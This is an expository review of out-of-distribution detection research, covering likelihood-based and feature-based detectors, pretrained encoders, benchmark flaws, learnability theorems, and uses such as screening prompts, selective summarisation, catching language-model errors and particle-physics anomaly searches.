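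A language model such as GPT-2 is a transformer trained on a large amount of outside data that assigns a likelihood to raw input. This combination is missing for images. In tests by Arora and colleagues, GPT-2's likelihood did far worse than chance on MNLI's antonym pairs but usually beat a classifier's confidence on texts from a different source, so raw likelihood is sometimes useful for text but unreliable.

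*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* trained a series of diffusion models on DINOv2 representations, varying the number of layers, the learning rate and the length of training. The models that fitted familiar images best, in bits per dimension, also detected outliers best, which supports the idea that misestimating the density harms detection. But Li and colleagues found the reverse when they worsened a Gaussian fit to a classifier's features, so the relation between fit and detection evidently depends on the representation and the family of models.

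The success of detection on representations does not prove that misestimation caused the failure on pixels. An encoder discards information, which changes the true distributions as well as the model's task. For a given pair of data sets, even a perfect model's likelihood could be misleading on pixels but useful after the encoder removes the background and texture.

### What outside data adds

The same study of DINOv2 representations also compared encoders, using ImageNet-1k as the familiar data. It fitted a diffusion model to each encoder's representations and averaged the AUROC over four sets of outliers: plants and animals, textures, general photographs, and a collection chosen to be difficult.

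| Encoder | Type | Labels in pre-training | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Transformer | No | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO | Transformer | No | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | No | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| ViT | Transformer | Yes | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| Swin | Transformer | Yes | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| DeiT | Transformer | Yes | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| RepVGG | Convolutional | Yes | 0.820 | 0.878 |
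| ResNet-50d | Convolutional | Yes | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| BiT | Convolutional | Yes | 0.817 | 0.852 |

The representation limits how well a detector can perform. Changing the encoder changes the likelihood's AUROC by as much as 0.31, while the two scores' AUROCs differ by at most 0.07 on the same encoder.

MAE and DINO have the same architecture, and both learned from ImageNet-1k without labels. ImageNet-1k is also the familiar data here, so neither had any outside data, and the difference of 0.23 between them must come from how they learned. On the photographs of plants and animals, MAE's representations gave an AUROC of 0.414 with the likelihood and 0.480 with nearest neighbours, both below chance. Outliers can therefore look more familiar than the familiar images in a representation too. MAE learns by filling in missing patches of pixels, and its representations may keep much of the low-level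 detail that misleads pixel likelihoods, but the study did not test this.

The average rose by 0.06 from DINO to DINOv2. DINOv2 learned from about a hundred times as many images, but its training method also changed, so the extra data may explain only part of the increase.

In *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, Kuang and Wong (2026) made a closer comparison, using small vision transformers of one architecture with and without pre-training on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1k. All the models classified ImageNet-1k, and the maximum softmax probability was the out-of-distribution score. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve with outliers as the positive class, for which guessing would give about 17.5%.

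Pre-training on the larger collection raised this figure by 7.6 points for an ordinary ViT, averaged over five sets of outliers, but lowered it by 3.3 points for DeiT3, a version with a different training recipe. The gain is the more trustworthy result because the two ViTs differed only in the data and the total training time, whereas the DeiT3 pair also differed in how training altered the images. Still, more data does not guarantee a better detector. Kuang and Wong were mainly interested in models stored with less numerical precision. When they reduced the networks to 4 bits, the ViT's gain shrank to 2.1 points and DeiT3's loss grew to 10.5.

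Outside data also has to suit the task. The study of encoders included a medical test in which the familiar images showed tissue without tumours and the outliers showed tumours. The likelihood reached an AUROC of only 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. It reached 0.815 with a smaller transformer trained on microscope images of tissue, and 0.894 with a larger one of the same kind. None of these detectors used labels for the familiar images.

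Bhuyan ran the corresponding experiment on small photographs, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. He fitted the same kind of diffusion model to the frozen representations of three pre-trained encoders and also measured nearest-neighbour distances.

| Encoder | SVHN, likelihood | SVHN, neighbours | CIFAR-100, likelihood | CIFAR-100, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.930 | 0.841 | 0.911 |
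| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.978 | 0.964 | 0.976 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.775 |

On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 scores about 0.77 with either nearest-neighbour distance or likelihood, so its representation must limit its score. On SVHN, the distance works very well and only the likelihood does badly. The flow that Kirichenko and colleagues fitted to EfficientNet's representations had the same weakness on SVHN. Evidently, a likelihood fitted to good representations can still miss outliers that a simple distance would detect.

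The pre-trained ResNet-50 also did worse than the smaller ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10, by 0.17 on SVHN and by 0.10 on CIFAR-100 when both used a diffusion likelihood. Here, training with CIFAR-10 labels helped more than pre-training a larger network on other photographs. DINOv2's pre-training more than made up for the lack of CIFAR-10 labels when the outliers came from CIFAR-100, but not when they came from SVHN.

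For models of pixels, outside data seems to help only if they are trained to contrast it with the in-distribution data. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that ordinary training on web pictures hardly changed how Glow ranks images, while training against those pictures brought Glow's AUROC on CIFAR-100 nearly level with that of the ResNet-18. Contrast during training may also explain part of the transformers' advantage. A network pre-trained to tell millions of images apart has to represent what distinguishes one kind of object from another, whereas maximum likelihood mostly rewards a network for predicting texture.

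### What is left for the architecture

In the study of encoders, ViT and Swin scored higher than all three convolutional networks, but the results for DeiT are evidence against attention being the reason. DeiT has the same architecture as the ViT, yet with likelihood it scored 0.829, in the middle of the range for the convolutional networks, and with nearest neighbours it scored below two of them.

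Pre-training data may explain this pattern. The study lists ImageNet-21k for all six encoders trained with labels. That looks like a mistake for DeiT, whose small version Kuang and Wong describe as trained on ImageNet-1k alone, and for BiT, because BiT-S is the name of the version trained without ImageNet-21k. If the listing is wrong for both, a transformer and a convolutional network with the same limited data detect outliers about equally well. The comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, in which ConvNeXt and a ViT both had ImageNet-21k labels, also supports this explanation. MLP-Mixer's results on CIFAR-100 show that a network without attention can match a ViT.

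Using a diffusion model may also have put the convolutional encoders at a disadvantage. Their representations have 2,048 or more values, compared with 768 or 1,024 for the transformers, and the paper suggests that fitting them might require a larger diffusion model. With nearest neighbours, which do not depend on such a fit, the best convolutional network was within 0.03 of the ViT.

Almost nobody has tested whether a transformer's own likelihood avoids the inversion when the transformer has no outside data. *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation* (2022) reports that a transformer, which estimated the likelihood of whole medical scans from a compressed version of each, did not rate the outliers as more likely than the familiar scans. The paper suggests that transformers could be more robust to the inversion. But iGPT, a transformer trained on CIFAR-10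 pixels, favours simple images about as strongly as the diffusion model does. The medical result may depend on the compression, or on the outliers being no simpler than the familiar scans.

The architecture is therefore the least supported of the three explanations, although transformers may make it easier to learn good representations from very large datasets. A direct test would train a ViT and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 alone, with the same labels, and score both with the same distance. Without that result, DINOv3's 0.970 on CIFAR-100 is evidence for combining large-scale pre-training with a score on representations, but it provides little evidence about the effect of attention.

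## What detectors built on learned features still miss

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance in DINOv3's representation ranks 97% of pairs correctly. Li and colleagues argue that detectors based on classifiers are unsound in principle, however well they do on such tests, because distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual and confidence scores measure whether its label is clear, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, in a network trained to tell cars from trucks, a photograph of a dog can have ordinary features and a clear label, "truck", if it shares the features that separate trucks from cars.

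### Missing features and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they used its features to detect dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The network didn't need to learn how cats differ from dogs to classify the three training classes.

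Three classes are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested two convolutional networks and two ViTs trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The outliers were textures, photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as a hand-curated set of 31,807 images from 637 other classes. For each combination, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both familiar images and outliers. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the hard sets. They call its remaining error irreducible for any score computed from those features, which is a little too strong, since a classifier with a curved boundary might do better.

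Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, and irrelevant features explain a large part of the difference. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and outlier features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average and nearly closed the gap to the oracle for the ViTs.

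A simple calculation shows why extra directions make outliers harder to detect. Suppose the features of familiar inputs are Gaussian with unit variance in $d$ directions, and outliers differ only by a shift of 4 in one of them. A familiar input's squared distance from the mean is about $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, and the shift adds 16 on average. With 32 directions, the standard deviation is 8 and the AUROC is about 0.88. With 768 directions, the standard deviation is about 39, so random variation hides most of the shift and the AUROC falls to about 0.61.

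The irrelevant directions differ from one kind of outlier to another, so a user cannot simply discard them. For one of the ViTs, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on textures and iNaturalist. ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, two methods designed to find the useful directions from familiar data alone, helped the ViTs little or not at all on ImageNet-OOD. The 10-point gain is therefore what a detector could achieve if the outliers were known in advance, much as the best possible test depends on their distribution.

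### Unclear labels

Confidence-based detectors can mistake a familiar image for an unfamiliar one when its label is unclear. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and human annotators gave them several labels. When Li and colleagues used just these photographs as the familiar images, scores based on the classifier's outputs separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

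Outliers can also have a clear label. At the threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of outliers across 14 networks and the three outlier sets. Even with the largest network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, it missed 56% of ImageNet-OOD images. Using the largest logit as the score instead lowered this to 45%.

The paper's language example is less convincing. BART, a transformer fine-tuned on sentence pairs from MNLI, failed to flag about 95% of the pairs from SNLI as out-of-distribution. But SNLI has the same task, with sentences taken from image captions, so BART's confident answers may well be correct.

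### Larger models and other remedies

Li and colleagues examined the usual remedies and found that each helps only in some cases. Adding the Mahalanobis score to the confidence score improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

Another remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for outliers. In one experiment, the familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the example outliers were cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outliers, since these resemble cups, but it did not reliably recognise hamsters and mice as outliers, since these are closer to porcupines.

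Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection on most datasets, though not on MNIST digits. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of the familiar classes that had been altered or came from a different source. Training a network to be less confident on all unusual images also makes it less confident on unusual images of familiar classes, such as a blurred photo of a cat.

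Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's own weights. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though outliers remain just as common. In one experiment, detection became worse with more training data.

Error falls slowly as networks get larger. Among twelve networks of increasing size, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14. The best of six practical scores performed much worse than the oracle at every size, and keeping only the relevant directions removed much of this difference.

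Generative models do not depend on class labels, but Li and colleagues reject them as well. In their one-dimensional example with two Gaussians, a model detects best as its mean $\mu$ goes to $-\infty$, even though its divergence from the true distribution, $\mu^2/2$, then grows without limit. The practical loss from using the true mean is smaller than this suggests, because a mean of −2 already achieves almost all of the possible gain in AUROC.

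In a second example, a collection contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, spread evenly over 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A perfect model of the breeds makes each dog breed a hundred times less likely than each cat breed, so it gives every dog a lower likelihood than every cat. These differences between breeds hinder detection if the aim is to find other animals. Li and colleagues conclude that a density model should use a coarser representation that keeps only the distinctions relevant to the user's definition of an outlier.

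### How far frozen models escape the criticism

The argument is strongest against a network that has learned only the familiar classes. DINOv3 learned from a vast range of unlabelled images, so its training did not push it to discard the features that separate a cat from a dog. Barkley and colleagues fitted only a mean and a covariance to its representations of the familiar data. The result on CIFAR-100, which contains leopards and many other animals, suggests that missing features are a much smaller problem for a network trained this broadly.

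The problem remains, though. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, DINOv3 ViT-L wrongly ranks about one in seven pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images on SSB-hard and one in eleven on NINCO. Barkley and colleagues list harder shifts as future work, where current representations still leave room for improvement.

Irrelevant features remain a problem for frozen models, perhaps a larger one, because a general-purpose representation contains many distinctions that a given user does not need. The familiar data do not show which distinctions will matter. Li and colleagues' results for DINOv2 are consistent with this, since an oracle could use the model's features far better than any practical score did. Similarly, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that models trained on images and text missed far fewer outliers when given the outliers' true names. In both cases the network had most of the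 necessary information, but the detector was missing information about the outliers.

### New to the task or new to the model

A pre-trained network may have seen the outliers before. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) define an outlier by the task. A classifier for CIFAR-100 classes should therefore flag anything else, even an object that was common in its pre-training data.

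The networks were pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, with or without labels, and only a new output layer was trained on the familiar classes. One set of outliers consisted of new photographs from 30 ImageNet classes, which were already covered in pre-training. For comparison, the other set was CIFAR-10, whose images differ from the pre-training images at least in resolution. The table gives AUROCs in percent with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.

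| Network and pre-training | CIFAR-10, confidence | Known ImageNet classes, confidence | Known ImageNet classes, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 73.9 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 (no labels) | 69.2 | 49.2 | 100.0 |
| ViT-S, labels | 75.7 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| ViT-S, DINO (no labels) | 73.3 | 56.6 | 100.0 |

Confidence detected the known classes better than it detected CIFAR-10 when pre-training used labels, but did far worse on the known classes when pre-training did not. Miyai and colleagues' explanation is that pre-training with labels pulls the representations of each ImageNet class into a compact group, which tends to stay outside the regions that the new output layer assigns to familiar classes. Pre-training without labels leaves the images of a class scattered, and some of them fall inside those regions. CLIP had the same weakness. With a new output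 layer for CIFAR-100, detection by confidence scored 68.0% on the known classes, compared with 93.4% for a ViT of the same size pre-trained with labels.

The nearest-neighbour distance, which does not use the output layer, was almost perfect. Image quality may explain some of that success, because the CIFAR images are enlarged from 32×32 pixels while the ImageNet photographs are sharp. But the distance still scored between 96.2% and 98.6% when the familiar data were ordinary photographs from Caltech-101, which suggests that previous exposure to the outliers harms some scores much more than others.

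Li and colleagues have some evidence that this exposure inflates the scores of pre-trained models on the standard benchmarks. They compared 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for the best ViT and ConvNeXt models, which had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, while accuracy hardly changed. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21k, so these networks had trained on the outliers, with their labels.

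But pre-training on a larger collection also improves features in general, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tests whether ImageNet-21k pre-training helps more on outlier classes that occur in ImageNet-21k than on those that do not, and finds no substantial difference. Memory of the outlier classes therefore probably does not explain most of the benefit. The test does not cover models trained on images from across the web, whose training data includes nearly every everyday object.

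### Familiar objects among the outliers

A benchmark can also make the opposite mistake and treat familiar objects as outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several popular outlier sets for ImageNet-1k and counted those that contained an object from its 1,000 classes.

| Outlier set | Images that contain a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
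| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from the choice of classes. For example, Places has a category for hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Others are accidents, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky.

The errors make detectors look worse than they are. A perfect detector set to accept 95% of familiar images would also accept about 95% of the 57% of Species images that contain familiar objects, so its measured miss rate would be $0.95\times57\%\approx54\%$. The errors lower the scores of better detectors more, because those detectors recognise more of the familiar objects. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the faulty images from Species, the share of outliers that a ViT missed fell by 33.2 percentage points with the Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 points with confidence.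 On Places, it fell by 26.3 and 19.6 points.

These errors therefore do not explain the good results of pre-trained transformers. But they weaken one example from Li and colleagues, who found that confidence was no better than chance on the "striped" category of the Textures set and took this as a sign of overconfidence. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, pictures in that category often show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, so some of the confident predictions were probably correct. The results on ImageNet-OOD are more reliable evidence because people curated that set by hand.

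To get a clean test, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, whose 5,879 images they checked one by one. Their best detector was a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and scored by the Mahalanobis distance, but it still failed badly on some classes:

| Outlier | Usually confused with | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% |
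| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

A detector can miss a distinction that a similar network makes, as the fur seal pictures show. A ViT that classifies ImageNet-21k, which has a fur seal class, labelled 92% of these pictures correctly and only 6% as sea lions. The detector's network was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but it was then fine-tuned on the 1,000 familiar classes, which do not include fur seals. Either fine-tuning removed the distinction or the distance score gave it too little weight.

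Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on simple artificial images. With the Mahalanobis distance, a ConvNeXt pre-trained on ImageNet-21k still classified every plain black, white and grey image as in-distribution, while the best ViT rejected them all. Detectors built on learned features can therefore also fail on the plain images to which Glow assigned high likelihoods, and a covered or broken camera can easily produce such images.

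### When detection can be learned

The detectors tested so far might fail only because nobody has found the right method. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a conference paper of 2022, ask when any method could succeed. Take a pair of distributions, one for familiar inputs and one for outliers, and let $\alpha$ be the share of outliers among future inputs. Leaving aside the task of classifying the familiar inputs, the error of a detector $h$ is

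$$r_\alpha(h)=\alpha\,m(h)+(1-\alpha)\,f(h),$$

where $m(h)$ is the share of outliers that $h$ misses and $f(h)$ the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags. Detection is learnable for a set of pairs if some algorithm $A$, which sees only a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar inputs, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[r_\alpha(A(S))\big]\le\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}r_\alpha(h)+\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to0,$$

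for every pair in the set and every $\alpha$. Here $\mathcal H$ contains the detectors that the algorithm can choose from. With enough familiar data, the algorithm must come close to the best of them.

If the set includes all pairs of distributions, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial $\mathcal H$, because the two distributions can overlap. When both can produce the same input, the best detector accepts it if outliers are rare and flags it if they are common. The training data contain no outliers, so a detector cannot learn from them which case applies. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which does not depend on the share of outliers.

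Even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if $\mathcal H$ has a finite VC dimension, every input is flagged by at least one detector in $\mathcal H$, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the detectors can divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way.) Ordinary neural networks have a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough.

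Digital images technically meet this condition, since the number of possible CIFAR-10 images is finite, at $256^{3072}$. But when there is a single familiar class, the theorem also requires $\mathcal H$ to contain nearly every way of dividing the inputs in two. No real network could represent that many divisions of $256^{3072}$ images, so this positive result has little practical use.

Other positive results depend on narrower assumptions. If the inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector comes close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate against every outlier distribution in the set. Fang and colleagues define far-OOD inputs as outliers separated from familiar inputs by a fixed distance, and detecting these is also learnable under suitable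 conditions. They leave near-OOD detection as an open question because some near outliers may overlap with the familiar data.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distributions. Even with this definition and no restriction on the detectors, detection is not always learnable when familiar inputs and outliers do not overlap, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. The reason is that any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions that differ on the inputs in between. Detection is learnable if familiar inputs and outliers are at least $\tau$ apart, or if they do not overlap and the density of either group is sufficiently smooth.

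When there is a gap, their method accepts an input only if no outlier distribution compatible with the sample could have produced it. This is equivalent to a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training input. It works once the training inputs cover the familiar region. In $d$ dimensions, the number needed to cover a region of width $R$ can grow roughly as $(R/\tau)^d$. Coverage is therefore infeasible for raw pixels, but much more feasible for a representation in which familiar inputs vary in few directions and the gap is wide.

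These theorems show that a detector needs some assumption about the outliers, and Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. The theorems do not show that any particular benchmark is hard, because they concern detectors that must succeed on every pair in a set. Garov and Chaudhuri consider a gap plausible in the representation of a suitably trained network, but whether it exists depends on the training. In the network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, the representations of cats and dogs overlapped even though the photographs are easy to tell apart.

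## What the results mean for recognising unfamiliar events

Researchers choose the outliers in a benchmark and usually include thousands of them. In practice, outliers may be rare, and nobody knows in advance what they will look like. In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) point out that researchers often train classifiers on equal numbers of signal and background examples, while the true share of signal in an experiment may be tiny, unknown or zero. A detector that does well on a balanced test can be almost unusable under those conditions.

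### When outliers are rare

In the 2020 tests on film reviews, BERT Large wrongly flagged 30.5% of familiar texts on average when set to catch 95% of outliers. If a detector with those rates screened a million inputs, 100 of them outliers, it would catch 95 outliers and raise about 305,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in about 3,200 would be correct. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, or about 105 for every outlier it caught.

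In general, if $\pi$ is the share of outliers among the inputs, $t$ the share of outliers caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With $\pi=0.0001$ and $t=0.95$, half of the alarms are correct only if $f$ is as low as one familiar input in about 10,500.

AUROC compares one outlier with one familiar input at a time, so its value is the same whether outliers are half of all inputs or one in ten thousand. It also summarises performance across all thresholds, including those that flag far more inputs than anyone could check. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs and outliers form two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.97, the figure for DINOv3 ViT-L on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Catching 95% of the outliers would also flag 15.5% of the familiar inputs. An operator who can tolerate only 1,000 false alarms per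 million inputs would catch about a third of the outliers.

The area under the precision–recall curve depends on how common outliers are, and Barkley and colleagues report it for their language tests. On CLINC150, ReSCOPED with Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.900, but its area under the precision–recall curve was only 0.669 with outliers as the positive class. A score that barely beat guessing had an area of 0.203, which suggests that nearly a fifth of the test requests were outliers. If only one request in ten thousand were an outlier, the area would be much smaller.

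### Checking a prompt before answering

A language model computes representations of the whole prompt before it writes its first word. A detector can use these representations to decide whether the model should answer or the system should pass the request elsewhere. Barkley and colleagues measured that such a check with ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds per prompt for Qwen3-4B on a single graphics card, or an hour and a half for a million prompts.

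False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem than the computation. In their example, the alarm threshold is the 99th percentile of scores for familiar requests, so about 1% of familiar requests, or 10,000 per million, would set it off. They also scored each prompt after every word. The familiar request dropped below the threshold only as more of it arrived, so a gate that acted on the first alarm would have rejected it. The example shows one familiar request and one outlier, and they did not test the gate in a running assistant.

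CLINC150 also has a fixed list of familiar request types, which a general-purpose assistant lacks. Hofmann and colleagues name this as an obstacle for large language models, whose training data are very broad, often secret, and spread over several training phases, making it unclear what "in-distribution" should mean. For now, the check suits an assistant with a limited job, such as answering questions about bank accounts.

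### Declining to summarize or translate

A system does not have to refuse every unfamiliar input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied selective generation, in which a system withholds only the outputs that are likely to be poor. Their summarizer was PEGASUS fine-tuned on BBC news, the same kind of model that Hofmann and colleagues later used to test AP-OOD.

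An obvious warning sign is perplexity, which is high when a model finds its own output hard to predict. But it had an AUROC of only 0.424 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, much as in the later tests of AP-OOD. Ren and colleagues proposed a distance instead. If $w$ is the average representation of the tokens in the summary, the score is

$$S(w)=\mathrm{MD}(w;\mu,\Sigma)-\mathrm{MD}(w;\mu_0,\Sigma_0),$$

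where MD is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The first mean and covariance come from the training summaries, the second from summaries that the model wrote for general web pages. This score had an AUROC of 0.958 on the same articles.

A model can still summarise an unfamiliar article well or a familiar one badly. Crowd workers rated the quality of summaries of 400 documents, 100 from each of four collections, from 1 to 5. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and these ratings, with signs set so that a positive value means the score predicts quality in the right direction. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation between them.

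| Score | BBC articles only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance score | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The distance hardly predicts which BBC summaries are good, but it identifies the collections that the summarizer handles badly. Combining the two scores gave the best average quality at almost every abstention rate. The system first withheld summaries of Reddit posts and casual dialogues, and it kept nearly all the news summaries until it was withholding about 30% of the total.

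Whether a missed outlier matters depends on what the system does with it. In the translation tests, none of the scores separated legal texts from the translator's familiar data (the best AUROC was 0.511). But legal texts were among those the system translated best, so a user would have wanted it to accept them.

### Catching a language model's errors

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu and colleagues use OOD scores to find wrong answers. They treat a language model as a classifier that picks the next token from a very large set of classes. Their best score measures how far the representation $z$ is from the point where another token $c$ would overtake the top token $\hat c$:

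$$D(z,c)=\frac{\big|(w_{\hat c}-w_c)^\top z+b_{\hat c}-b_c\big|}{\|w_{\hat c}-w_c\|},$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the output layer. They divide this distance by the length of $z-\mu$, where $\mu$ stands for the average training representation, then average over the likeliest alternatives and over all tokens in the answer. A small average means the model was often close to choosing differently.

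With Llama-3.2-3B, the score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 69.2% on commonsense questions and 76.4% on school mathematics problems, compared with 63.2% and 69.6% for perplexity. The score needs only one answer and added less than a millisecond per token. Its advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

This score measures uncertainty more than unfamiliarity. A language model's training data are too large to average, so Liu and colleagues replace $\mu$ with a point computed from the output layer alone. For a related score, they also tried a real average, taken from the training questions of the commonsense test. Using it lowered that score's AUROC from 66.1% to 62.8%, slightly below that of perplexity. The results therefore do not show that language models go wrong because a question is unlike their training data.

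The results also don't show that a good detector has to look inside the model. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested how much a model's hidden states add to a baseline that uses only what is visible from outside. The baseline was trained on labelled errors and combined the answer, its length and form, the full text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. One task was to recall codes from two public catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, where an answer is wrong if it contains a code that does not exist. The other was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity. The table gives AUROCs.

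| Task | Model | Baseline | With hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling codes | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9905 |
| Recalling codes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9752 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8221 | 0.8498 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7689 | 0.8075 |

The gain on the first task is tiny because the baseline already ranks almost all pairs correctly. In all four rows, the gain amounts to between 14% and 17% of the wrongly ranked pairs. Hidden states contain some information that the baseline lacks, but much less than their performance alone suggests. For Llama on the first task, they scored 0.9148 by themselves but added only 0.0040 to the baseline's score.

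### An unusual input and an event made of ordinary ones

All these applications judge one input at a time, but an unfamiliar event can consist of inputs that are each ordinary. Suppose a clinic sees about 100 patients with a cough in a normal week and 200 in the first week of an epidemic. None of the 200 need be unusual. But if patients fall ill independently, the weekly count normally varies by only about 10, so an excess of 100 is overwhelming evidence that something has changed.

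Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, call this a collective anomaly. They describe the observed data as a mixture,

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)=(1-\lambda)\,p_b(x)+\lambda\,p_s(x),$$

where $p_b$ is the familiar background, $p_s$ the unknown signal and $\lambda$ its share. An outlier detector can find the signal only if it falls where $p_b$ is low. If it falls where familiar inputs are common, even perfect knowledge of $p_b$ does not help with a single input, although a large enough sample can still reveal that $\lambda$ is above zero.

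The evidence for pre-trained transformers covers only unusual single inputs. In this literature, the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues comes closest to a collective test because it scored batches of images, but every image in an outlier batch was itself an outlier. The results are therefore not evidence that the method would notice a small excess of ordinary images. Similarly, a high AUROC on CIFAR-100 is evidence that a detector can recognise an unfamiliar picture, but not that it would notice an epidemic that appears as a small excess of ordinary cases.

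Other methods exist for that purpose. If a good sample of the background is available, a two-sample test can compare it with the new data as a whole. Otherwise, Amram and colleagues recommend training a classifier to tell apart two mixed samples, one with a larger share of signal, $f_1$, than the other, $f_2$. With $r=p_s(x)/p_b(x)$, its ideal score is

$$\frac{f_1\,r+1-f_1}{f_2\,r+1-f_2},$$

which rises with $r$ whenever $f_1>f_2$. The classifier therefore learns to rank inputs by the Neyman–Pearson ratio without a single labelled example, and because $r$ is a ratio of densities, the choice of coordinates does not affect it. The method assumes that the background is the same in both samples. If there is very little signal, the classifier mostly learns chance differences between them. As with single inputs, no test can detect every possible alternative.

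### Searching for unknown particles

Particle physicists already use density models to look for things that no theory has specified. They call each recorded collision an event, but here it is a single input. In *Search for Beyond the Standard Model physics with anomaly detection*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) examined collisions at the Large Hadron Collider that produced at least four electrons or muons. The anomaly detector was RealNVP, the kind of flow that assigned higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to clothes. The collaboration trained it on simulated collisions that follow known physics, each described by at most 15 quantities, such as total momentum and the combined mass of two particles. The score is the log-density, rescaled so that the least likely simulated collision gets 1 and the most likely gets 0.

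The main thresholds rejected 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the simulated background. The data consisted of three groups of 4,097, 77 and 21 collisions. The collaboration compared the number of collisions above each threshold with the number known physics predicts, and found no significant excess.

This design copes well with false alarms because only a clear excess of alarms over the expected number would count as a discovery. At the strictest threshold, about four of the 4,097 collisions would pass even if there were nothing new to find. The flow picks out unusual inputs, and the number of them is then used to test for an unfamiliar event.

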